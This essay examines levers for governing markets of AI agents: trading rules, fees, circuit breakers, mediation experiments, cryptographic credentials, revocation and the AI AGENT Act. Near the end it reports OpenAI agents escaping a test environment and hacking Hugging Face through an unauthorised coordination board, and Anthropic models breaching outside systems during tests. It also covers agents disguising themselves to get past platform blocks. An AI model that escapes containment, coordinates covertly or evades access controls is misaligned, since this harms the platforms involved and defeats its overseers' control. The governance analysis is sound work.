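With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the population's score on a set of maths problems rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average run reached only 43.9%. The same model working alone, without the limits on each agent's role and output length, scored 51.9%, so the economy usually did worse than the single agent. On financial questions, the economy did better than the single agent, averaging 52.5% compared with 45.0%.

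Bidding contributed less to the financial result than replacement did. The average fell to 48.0% without the auction, to 33.5% when wealthy agents produced no copies, and to 26.0% when the system stopped adding corrected versions of failed agents.

No one told the agents when to act, but the designers chose the rewards, the rent, the starting wealth of newcomers and the maximum population. They also set each newcomer's bid just above its rivals' bids, which guaranteed it at least one chance to act. When Qi and colleagues raised the rent tenfold, or made the reward much larger or smaller, the average maths score fell by two to five percentage points. In an open market, no single designer can set all these conditions.

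In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a way to divide rule-making when agents have different owners. People would set basic rules that agents could not change, such as the minimum deposit and the point at which the system freezes an agent. Agents would vote on working rules such as budgets, deadlines and quality standards. Programs on a public blockchain would then apply both sets of rules. This follows Hayek's distinction fairly closely, because people would provide the framework without directing the work. But the rules would bind only agents that trade through AgentCity, so an agent that disliked them could trade elsewhere.

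### What each lever requires

Steering a market means changing its aggregate outcome without commanding each participant. The main methods differ in who can use them and how easily participants can avoid them.

| Lever | Who could use it | What they must observe | How participants can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading rules | Whoever runs a marketplace | Bids, offers and trades | Trade on another site or directly |
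| Taxes and fees | Marketplaces, payment services, states | Each taxable act and who owes the tax | Use an untaxed channel, or combine many small deals |
| Information shown to participants | Marketplaces, rating services | What participants can already find out | Collect the information themselves |
| Transaction delays | Marketplaces, payment services | When each order arrives | Use a faster marketplace |
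| Circuit breakers | Marketplaces; owners, for their own agents | Sudden changes in trading, ideally on all platforms | Move to a platform that is still open |
| Mediation | Any two traders who trust the same mediator | Whether both sides delivered | Refuse to use the mediator |

### Trading rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how much trading rules matter when everything else stays the same. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome was three trades with a combined gain of 120. Chupilkin ran 10 markets of five periods for each combination of four language models and five trading rules.

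| Trading rule | Share of possible gains | Average trades | Buyers' share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches them (a call market) | 88.6% | 2.55 | Less than half |
| Traders arrive one by one and accept or post offers (a continuous double auction) | 71.5% | 2.42 | Less than half |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
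| Random pairs each exchange one proposal | 56.4% | 1.91 | About half |

The call market did best because a program handled the hardest part, deciding who should trade with whom. Part of the loss from private bargaining comes from its rule, because chance often pairs a buyer with the wrong seller. With these values and costs, even perfect bargainers would realise only about 84% of the gains on average.

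The best rule depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised all the gains in the call market but only 35% in the continuous double auction, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised 64% in the call market and 81% in the continuous double auction. An operator might therefore have to change its rules as new models arrive.

A market's rules also determine who wants to stay in it. The total gains were almost the same whether buyers or sellers posted prices, but sellers earned about five times as much when buyers posted them as when sellers did. If one marketplace had buyers post prices and another had sellers post them, sellers would favour the first and buyers the second. An operator can choose a rule that suits one side only if it doesn't need the other side to keep coming.

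Some markets decide who gets what without using prices. Nurseries, for example, may allocate places by matching families' preferences with their own priorities. In a method called deferred acceptance, every family applies to its first choice. Each nursery provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected families then apply to their next choice, and this continues until none of them has anywhere left to apply. Families can't gain by lying about their preferences.

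*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared formal matching methods with free negotiation between language-model agents, in settings that represented jobs, high schools and nurseries. The formal methods generally led to more efficient matches. They also led to more stable ones, meaning that fewer pairs of participants would have preferred each other to the partners they got. The agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments.

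But the agents' honesty didn't always follow the theory. Lying can't help under top trading cycles, a method in which participants exchange places in closed loops, but it sometimes can under a more efficient variant of deferred acceptance. The agents still weren't always more truthful under top trading cycles. So a proof that lying is pointless doesn't reliably predict how often agents will lie. An owner could also instruct an agent to misreport.

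### Taxes, fees and information

A tax can discourage behaviour that takes one agent little effort but burdens others. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest a small tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial trades. Suppose an assistant would send 1,000 offers to save its user 5 euros. At 1 cent per message, the tax would be 10 euros, so the assistant would stop much sooner. The tax on an ordinary booking with ten messages would be only 10 cents.

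Tomašev and colleagues also propose charging for specific harms. An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. The database could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for a new, verifiable one. The operator would need a good way to measure redundancy, and they acknowledge that some redundancy is useful. They have not tested these proposals.

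The drop in x402 payments after the largest facilitator began to charge suggests that small fees can affect behaviour. But a flat fee discourages useful deals along with wasteful ones. It also favours large companies, whose agents can settle matters among themselves without sending messages that incur the fee.

A marketplace can also change what participants see. Language-model sellers could sustain high prices when they saw the full history of their rivals' prices, so a marketplace might show that history to buyers but not to sellers. This would work only as long as sellers found it too expensive to collect the prices themselves using agents that pose as customers.

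In other cases, participants could decide for themselves what to reveal. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without disclosing the facts behind it. A traveller's assistant could prove that it can afford a room at 150 euros without revealing a budget of 400, which the hotel might use to raise the price. This requires no central controller, but the hotel has to accept the proof.

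### Delays and halts

Reid and colleagues, drawing on Hadfield and Koh, suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting trade to protect the whole market. A delay gives companies, regulators and other agents time to respond before a small disturbance grows. Reid and colleagues also suggest clearance periods, which protect a principal from its own agent's mistakes by letting the principal cancel a deal the agent has already made.

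However, a delay can make a market less stable if it leaves agents acting on old prices. In the two-hotel example, the swings die out when 30% of assistants reconsider each week. If their bookings took effect a week after the decision, the same 30% would make the swings grow, because guests would keep moving to a hotel that was no longer cheaper. A call market avoids this problem because, although traders have to wait, the program sets the price using all their current orders.

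Delays are also hard to maintain when platforms compete. An assistant that books through a slow platform may lose the last room to one that books through a fast platform, so each user has a reason to switch even if everyone would prefer a slower market.

A circuit breaker slows or stops trading when something unusual happens. Tomašev and colleagues list possible triggers, including a sudden rise in the number of transactions, one group of agents taking most of a resource, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. A platform might first raise fees or limit how often certain agents can act, and pause all non-essential activity only in an emergency. Activity would resume once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

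During the Flash Crash, prices began to recover after a five-second pause in futures trading, which shows that a halt can help. But the futures contract traded on a single exchange, so sellers could not sell it on another one during the pause. By then, the shock had already spread to the stock market.

Hotel bookings are easier to move. Suppose platform A handles 60% of a city's bookings, and B and C handle 20% each. If A halts and its users' assistants divide evenly between the other two, B and C each get 2.5 times their usual number of bookings. If B has a circuit breaker that trips at twice its usual volume, it halts too, and C is left with five times its usual number. The halts would not stop the rush, and they might bring down a platform that was working normally. How many bookings would move depends on how many assistants have accounts on several platforms and whether those platforms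 offer the same rooms.

To prevent this, someone would have to halt all the platforms together, and no one can do that now. Each platform can stop its own trading, a payment network can stop its own payments, and a state can give orders to companies within its jurisdiction. But Reid and colleagues point out that open environments have no central party with the authority to enforce a shutdown across deployments. Two proposed designs leave out the open part of the economy. Reid and colleagues propose circuit breakers that respond to switching between marketplaces, but only where the participating organisations have agreed to common rules. Tomašev and colleagues assume a sandbox separated from the open internet, with a central directory of every agent.

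Platforms could agree in advance to halt together. But any platform that stayed open during a halt would gain the others' customers, so the agreement would need a penalty for breaking it.

A halt must also stop work that agents have delegated. If a stopped agent has already asked three others to buy tickets, those purchases may still go ahead. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every task an agent delegates, which is feasible in a sandbox but difficult when some agents operate elsewhere. Without waiting for any of this, owners can limit how fast their own agents trade and how much they spend. Reid and colleagues recommend such limits but note that the right thresholds are hard to choose.

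### Mediation

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares eight ways of organising a market in which agents can cheat. Eighteen agents, all running the model DeepSeek-V3, are split into three groups of six, and each group makes a different good. Making a unit costs an agent 1, and consuming a unit of a good it can't make gains it 3. An agent that makes two units and exchanges each for a unit of another good therefore has a net gain of 4. Each agent barters with seven to nine neighbours. When it receives an offer, it can accept, reject or take the goods without giving anything back.

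Each market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added agents programmed to always cheat, bringing their total to four after round 50, eight after round 100, and 16 after round 150, when they made up almost half of the market.

| Condition | How it works | Average gain per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides ask | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents see reputation scores and can drop or request trading links | 1,352 |
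| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends agents that misbehave | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Agents can talk, with no formal mechanism | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays the victim 6 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 1,105 |
| Court | An agent pays 1 to file a complaint, and a guilty party pays 5 | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent pays 1 to take 3 away from another | 685 |

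Mediation worked by preventing cheating instead of punishing it. The agents voted on the mediator's rules at the start, then decided for each trade whether to use it. If both sides did, neither could keep its own goods and take the other's. The mediator was free, and agents used it for 58% of trades. Its advantage over messages alone grew from 41 points in the first 50 rounds to 124 in the last 50, as the number of cheats increased.

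The other mechanisms had drawbacks that discouraged agents from using them. Punishing a cheat benefits everyone, but only the punisher bears the loss, so each agent preferred to leave it to others. Contracts took several steps to arrange, and agents broke 21% of those that came due. Agents made only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could simply talk. Reputation scores did slightly worse than messages alone, perhaps because knowing who cheats is of little use to an agent that can't change partners. Scores combined with the freedom to change partners came second.

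Ng and Shen then tried to break mediation with cheats that were themselves language models, and rewrote the cheats' instructions six times. Under the most damaging version, the cheats mentioned real trades and added accusations nobody could check, such as a claim that a partner was giving its best deals to someone else. Even when a mediator guarantees that a trade is safe, agents may not trust each other enough to propose it. The cheats sent 1,099 of these messages and 766 offers meant to waste honest agents' goods and attention. In rounds 51 to 100, trade between honest agents fell by 28.5%. Over the whole run, their average gain fell by 13.3%, to 1,350.

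Ng and Shen conclude that attackers could weaken mediation but not defeat it. But the market with messages alone also survived. Its honest agents earned only 11% less in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, although nearly half the participants were by then programmed to cheat. Ng and Shen report no run that tested the most damaging attack on a market without mediation, so it is unclear how much the mediator helped the market survive.

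Ng and Shen also ran each condition only once. One of the six attacks raised honest agents' gains by 14%, an effect about as large as both the harm from the worst attack and the gap between first and second place. They suggest that the cheats in that attack acted as extra trading partners, but the increase could also be due to chance. Mediation's lead over private punishment is probably too large to be luck, but its lead over changing partners is less certain.

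Mediation suits an open market unusually well, because two traders can agree on a mediator without asking anyone else. If a cheat refuses, an honest trader can walk away. The main difficulty is that a real mediator has to check what each side delivers. An escrow service can hold a payment until a file arrives, but it can't easily tell whether a hotel room was quiet. A real mediator would also charge for its work, could make mistakes and might be dishonest, whereas the one in the experiment was free and infallible.

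### Missions and equal budgets

These levers all influence how agents trade, but a government may also care about what the trade achieves. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "mission economies", markets that reward agents for progress towards a public goal. They propose trials such as managing a university's electricity grid and allocating water in a farming district. A university could pay agents to move electricity use away from peak hours and let them work out how. Whoever pays doesn't need to control the agents, but must offer enough money to make the work worthwhile.

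*Economy of Minds* gives some support to paying by results. In one of its tasks, agents looked for energy-efficient ways to run calculations on a chip, and the system rewarded only new records. The agents repeatedly found a design pattern that chip engineers know is effective, though nobody had described it to them. But energy use on a chip is easy to measure. If the university paid for reductions compared with the previous week, an agent could waste electricity this week to earn more next week.

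Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that earlier mission policies, designed for people and companies, have yet to succeed in many areas. They report five criticisms: planners oversimplify the problem, rely too much on direction from above, involve too narrow a range of people, favour particular industries and overlook harm to other goals. Agents might help people carry out a mission more cheaply, but these criticisms are mostly about how people choose and define the mission, which better coordination between agents would not fix.

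Equal-budget auctions are a way to share scarce resources fairly among people whose agents compete for them. Tomašev and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for resources such as computing time or access to data. The result is fair if it passes the envy test: no user would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

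Suppose Maya and Omar each have 100 credits. Maya's agent buys an hour on a fast computer for 70, and Omar's buys an hour on a slower one for 40. Maya has 30 credits left and Omar has 60. If Omar would rather have had the fast computer and 30 credits, his agent could have bid more for it. Since it didn't, Omar has no reason to envy Maya, as long as his agent understood what he wanted. If he had started with only 50 credits, he could not have afforded the fast computer at that price, so the auction might have left him envying Maya.

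Equal budgets don't guarantee equal bargaining power. Tomašev and colleagues note that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same computer, and that people without agents would need some other protection. Budgets stay equal only if users can't buy credits with ordinary money. The auctioneer must also own or control the resources, or a wealthy user who loses the auction can rent a computer elsewhere.

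Extra identities would undermine the auction more directly. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to 100 credits each, and one of them registers another 1,000 names. That person controls just over half of all the credits and can outbid everyone else for whatever they want most. To prevent this, the auctioneer would need proof that each budget belongs to a different person. Checking the results name by name would not reveal the problem, because every name started with the same 100 credits. The auction could pass the envy test for all 2,000 names even if the other 999 people envied the one who had cheated.

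## What can rules on entry and exit achieve?

Rules on entry can provide a check on who is behind each name, which an auctioneer needs before bidding starts if it wants to give each person one budget. Rules on exit determine what an agent has to settle before it leaves. Both need a point that agents must pass through, such as a marketplace's sign-up page or a payment service, where someone has the power to turn them away.

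Suppose a small travel company wants an AI agent to book hotel rooms in a marketplace and resell them to travellers in packages. Before the agent starts, the marketplace could require a named principal, a credential that hotels can verify, spending limits, and a deposit or insurance. While the agent trades, someone must be able to revoke its permission. When the company shuts it down, someone has to deal with the trips already sold but not yet delivered.

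### Naming the principal

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a US Senate discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, would register the companies that provide consumer agents rather than each agent. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Their agents could then use special interfaces on large online platforms.

Registering companies rather than individual agents avoids much of the trouble that turnover causes. A provider could replace its agent every day, or run 1,000 copies, and the register would not change. The provider would also have to take reasonable measures to keep all its agents within the rules. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so a fault that spread through many copies could lead to very large fines.

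The draft's weak point is its initial check, which lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies, with an evaluation to follow within 180 days. Most x402 wallets were active for a single day, so a dishonest provider could be gone long before anyone evaluated it.

### How a credential works

A hotel also needs to know that the agent contacting it really belongs to the company on the register. A cryptographic credential can prove this in five steps:

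1. The travel company generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key, and keeps the private key secret.
2. An issuer, such as a government agency or a card network, checks the company's documents. It then signs a digital statement that the public key belongs to the company's agent, which may book rooms for up to 500 euros each until 31 March.
3. The agent sends this statement to a hotel, which uses the issuer's own public key to confirm the signature.
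4. The hotel sends a random number, and the agent signs it with the private key. A thief who had copied only the statement couldn't do this.
5. The hotel checks that the issuer hasn't withdrawn the credential and that the booking is within its limits.

The hotel now knows which company is behind the booking, but not which model runs the agent or whether the agent will keep its promises. It also can't tell copies of the agent apart if they share a key.

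Each hotel can enforce the limit of 500 euros per booking on its own. To stop copies from jointly exceeding a total limit, every hotel would have to check one shared record before accepting a booking, as in the design Zhu and Wang tested.

Many details are still open. NIST, the US standards institute, asks in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be permanent or last for one task, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. An identity that lasts for one task is less useful to a thief, but the agent can't build a reputation under it.

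NIST hopes to adapt existing login standards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. One of them, OAuth, lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. OAuth works only if the platform that holds the account chooses to support it.

### Revocation

Suppose someone steals the travel company's private key. The company notices and tells the issuer, the issuer adds the credential to a public list, and each hotel downloads the list and starts refusing the agent. Until then, the thief can keep booking. A thief who makes one 200-euro booking every ten seconds spends 72,000 euros an hour. If hotels download the list once a day, the thief could spend up to about 1.7 million euros after the company reports the theft.

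The issuer could instead make credentials that expire after ten minutes and renew them automatically unless the company objects. The loss after the report would then be at most 12,000 euros, even if no hotel ever downloaded a list. But an outage of more than ten minutes at the issuer would stop every agent.

Warner's draft would require standards for real-time revocation and an easy way for users to withdraw permission. An agent passing work to another company's AI system could not transfer a user's authority without the user's express permission, and the second agent would have the same duties as the first.

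Even instant revocation affects only deals with parties that check credentials.

In an open economy, participants also have to agree on which issuers to trust. Anyone can generate keys and sign statements, so a hotel in Porto has little reason to believe an unknown issuer in Jakarta. An issuer that earns a fee for each credential may not check applicants carefully. The draft would let the FTC recognise independent certification bodies, but not those that are owned by a single provider or platform or get most of their revenue from one. This would prevent one customer from controlling a body, but a body with many paying customers could still attract more by being lenient.

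Other agents never register. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had hacked into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. About 700 agents carried out the attack, and over 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm argues that the incident shows the value of the bill's security duties and of platforms' right to revoke access. But Hugging Face could not have stopped these agents by revoking their access, because they had never asked for it.

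### Deposits, insurance and exit

A deposit gives customers something to claim against if an agent or its principal disappears. Suppose the travel company sells trips worth 2,000 euros a day and customers pay 30 days in advance. At any time, it owes customers about 60,000 euros' worth of travel. A deposit of 5,000 euros, paid once at admission, covers a twelfth of that. If the company runs more copies of its agent, it could owe another 60,000 euros' worth within an afternoon. So the deposit has to grow with what the company owes, or the marketplace has to cap the agent's advance payments at what the deposit covers.

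Full cover would tie up money that a small company may not have. Insurance is cheaper because it pools the risk. If one such company in 100 fails each year, owing 60,000 euros, the average cost is 600 euros per company a year. The EU's Package Travel Directive already requires sellers of package holidays to protect customers' prepayments against the seller's insolvency.

But pooling works only if the companies mostly fail separately. Suppose 1,000 travel companies rent the same agent and each pays a premium of 600 euros a year, so the insurer collects 600,000 euros. If a bad update makes every copy sell trips at half their cost, and all the companies fail, the claims come to 60 million euros. An insurer would therefore want to know which model each customer uses and limit how many rely on the same one. Few other parties would have both a reason to measure this concentration and the power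 to demand the information.

To retire its agent in an orderly way, the travel company first stops it from selling but still lets it pay hotels, change bookings and issue refunds. The company lists the open obligations and assigns each one to a new agent or an employee. It keeps the records, and the marketplace holds the deposit until the last traveller has come home and the complaint period has ended. The issuer revokes the credential only after that, because the agent could not pay refunds if its credential were revoked on the first day. A credential therefore needs a "winding down" status as well as "valid" and "revoked".

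A company that wants to cheat its customers will not follow these steps. The marketplace can then use only the money it already holds from the company and the name it has on record, so its ability to enforce exit duties depends on what it required at entry.

### Separate currencies, exchange limits and test markets

A market can also limit the harm from agents it can't vet by controlling what passes between it and the wider economy. One such control is the supervised agent currency that Tomašev and colleagues suggest. Suppose agents in a travel market hold credits worth 10 million euros, and the operator exchanges at most 200,000 euros' worth a day. If prices collapse and owners try to withdraw 5 million, the last of them will wait 25 days. The delay gives the operator time to find the fault and perhaps reverse some trades.

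The limit also causes problems on ordinary days. A hotel that earns 10,000 euros in credits every day but can exchange only 2,000 can't pay its staff, so it will refuse credits or charge higher prices to customers who pay with them. The operator therefore has to set the limit well above normal trade, which lets owners withdraw more in a rush. The queue can itself cause a rush, because an owner with slight doubts has a reason to withdraw before others do. Owners might also sell credits for euros at a discount, outside the operator's control. And if the limit applies to each name, an owner can get round it with Sybil identities.

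Also, a currency barrier stops only money. If agents inside the market book every room in a city by mistake, travellers outside it can't find a room, whatever currency the agents used. If hotels outside copy the prices inside, a false price spreads without any exchange. A separate currency doesn't help either when the same faulty model runs on both sides.

In a test market, newcomers trade with play money or small sums before they get full access. This could reveal an agent that bids absurdly or never delivers. But an agent that passes may behave differently later, because a model's behaviour depends partly on the other participants, as the mixed asset markets showed, and because a developer can replace the model after the test.

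The test environment also has to actually be closed. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed environment to the internet. OpenAI's agents also escaped from an environment that was meant to be isolated. An operator that relies on an impermeable barrier therefore has to keep testing the barrier as well as the agents.

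### Who makes the rules now?

Private bodies have gone furthest with payments. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Linux Foundation announced the launch of the x402 Foundation, which governs the x402 protocol. Its 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google, Stripe and Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that created the protocol. Several of the companies that control access to card payments therefore also help govern the main alternative for agents. The protocol requires no account or subscription, so it has no admission stage at which to check a principal.

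As of late August, the US government had issued no rules of its own on agents' payments. NIST is working on identity, but its concept paper is mainly about agents within an organisation's own systems, which is the easiest case. NIST accepted comments until 2 April 2026. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, it received over 600 formal responses, and the project to demonstrate the technology was still planned.

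Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate commerce committee. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when a properly registered agent does something its user never authorised. The firm's example is a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive room than the user expected. The hotel would know from the registration whose agent it was, but not who has to pay.

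The EU's AI Act is binding law but has no separate category for agents. It regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is and adds duties for developers of general-purpose models. Providers will have to register certain high-risk systems in an EU database, but booking a hotel isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The Act also requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This rule protects people, so it doesn't clearly require a shopping agent to identify itself to a shop's software.

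Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends clear human accountability and limits on what agents can access. Like NIST's work, it helps a careful organisation govern its own agents but doesn't control who enters a market.

### May a platform refuse a customer's agent?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in a court dispute over an agent that Amazon's customers want to use. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently in the store. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product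 that threatened its advertising and upselling.

On 9 March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon and barred the agent, even though customers had given it permission. The appeals court soon put the order on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and overturned it on 4 August.

The August ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under anti-hacking law. When a user asks Comet's assistant to buy something, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the court found that the user accesses Amazon with the help of a tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one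 whose company contacts the platform directly. Two agents making the same purchase for the same customer could therefore have different legal positions if one works through the customer's computer and the other contacts the platform from a data centre.

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). This latest ruling left the August decision in place. Both decisions are about a temporary order, so the case continues. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

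Amazon now relies on those terms. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, a day after it began to block Muse, an assistant from Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) sums up Amazon's objections as security, privacy and transparency. Amazon objects, among other things, that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that it can't see users' passwords.

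The two sides disagree about whose tool the agent is. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which are separate businesses and should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. If the agent belongs to the customer, a better comparison is the Carterfone decision of 1968, which forced monopoly telephone companies to let users attach their own devices to the network. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* cites that decision as a precedent for the bill. A shopping agent fits neither comparison exactly. It follows the customer's instructions, but a company that may compete with the store continues to operate it. Unlike a telephone, it can also change what the store earns, for example by ignoring advertisements.

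The dispute also gives agents a reason to hide. Amazon can easily block an agent that identifies itself, while one that looks like an ordinary browser may get through. A rule that requires identification will therefore work poorly unless it also limits the grounds for refusal. Warner's draft combines the two for platforms with more than 50 million US customers:

| Who could exclude an agent | On what grounds | What the provider could do |
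|---|---|---|
| The user | Any | Nothing |
| The platform | The provider isn't registered, the user has withdrawn consent, or the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity | Complain to the FTC |
| The platform | The agent doesn't meet the platform's privacy or security standards | Fix the problem, provisionally within 14 days, or appeal to the FTC |
| The FTC | The provider or its agent has broken its duties to users | Depends on rules the FTC would write |

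However, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the bill would create a separate access route for agents and doesn't address agents that control a user's browser, as Comet's does. As long as agents can use the browser instead, a provider may be able to avoid the duties of registration.

### Objections to registration and the replies

Registration creates a record of who sent which agent to do what. If a traveller's assistant shows the same identity everywhere, hotels can link its purchases and estimate how much the traveller will pay. Warner's draft bans providers, but not hotels, from using customers' data for advertising or profiling. A better defence is a credential that proves only that a registered provider vouches for the agent. The issuer would keep the principal's name and disclose it under a court order, but its records would attract thieves.

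Some people also have good reasons to avoid identifying themselves to a platform. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a court brief filed jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that Amazon's reading of anti-hacking law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Compulsory identification could have a similar effect. If a store recognises a reporter's agents and shows them special prices, the reporter can't find out whether it charges some customers more. An exemption for research would help, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

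Small entrants would bear a larger burden per user. If registration, audits and records cost 20,000 euros a year, a provider with a million users pays 2 cents per user, while one with 200 users pays 100 euros. The draft's definition of a provider also includes a person who runs an agent only for personal use. Supporters reply that small providers are worse off without a common register, because they must ask each platform separately for permission and have no right to get it. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) presents the bill as a way to open digital markets to competition and let users change agents freely. That is plausible for a startup that needs access to a few very large platforms, if the FTC keeps the cost of registration low.

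Registration could also strengthen the platforms it is meant to restrain. They would write their own privacy and security standards and could keep an agent out while its provider tried to meet them. Two weeks without access might ruin a new provider but hardly affect an established one. The draft requires platforms to publish their standards, give reasons for each refusal and report it to the FTC, which can overturn refusals that are arbitrary or that the platform's evidence doesn't support. These safeguards would help more against open favouritism than against a reasonable-sounding standard that suits the platform's own assistant.

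Finally, strict rules may push trade to places without rules, though registration could still be useful without being universal. A hotel could let registered agents pay on arrival and require the rest to pay when they book. Travellers could pay registered sellers in advance and others only on delivery. Unregistered agents could still trade, but mostly in deals that don't leave them in debt. This arrangement needs no central controller, but it works only while hotels and travellers have enough reason to insist on it. A hotel with empty rooms may stop asking for credentials if a competitor has already stopped.
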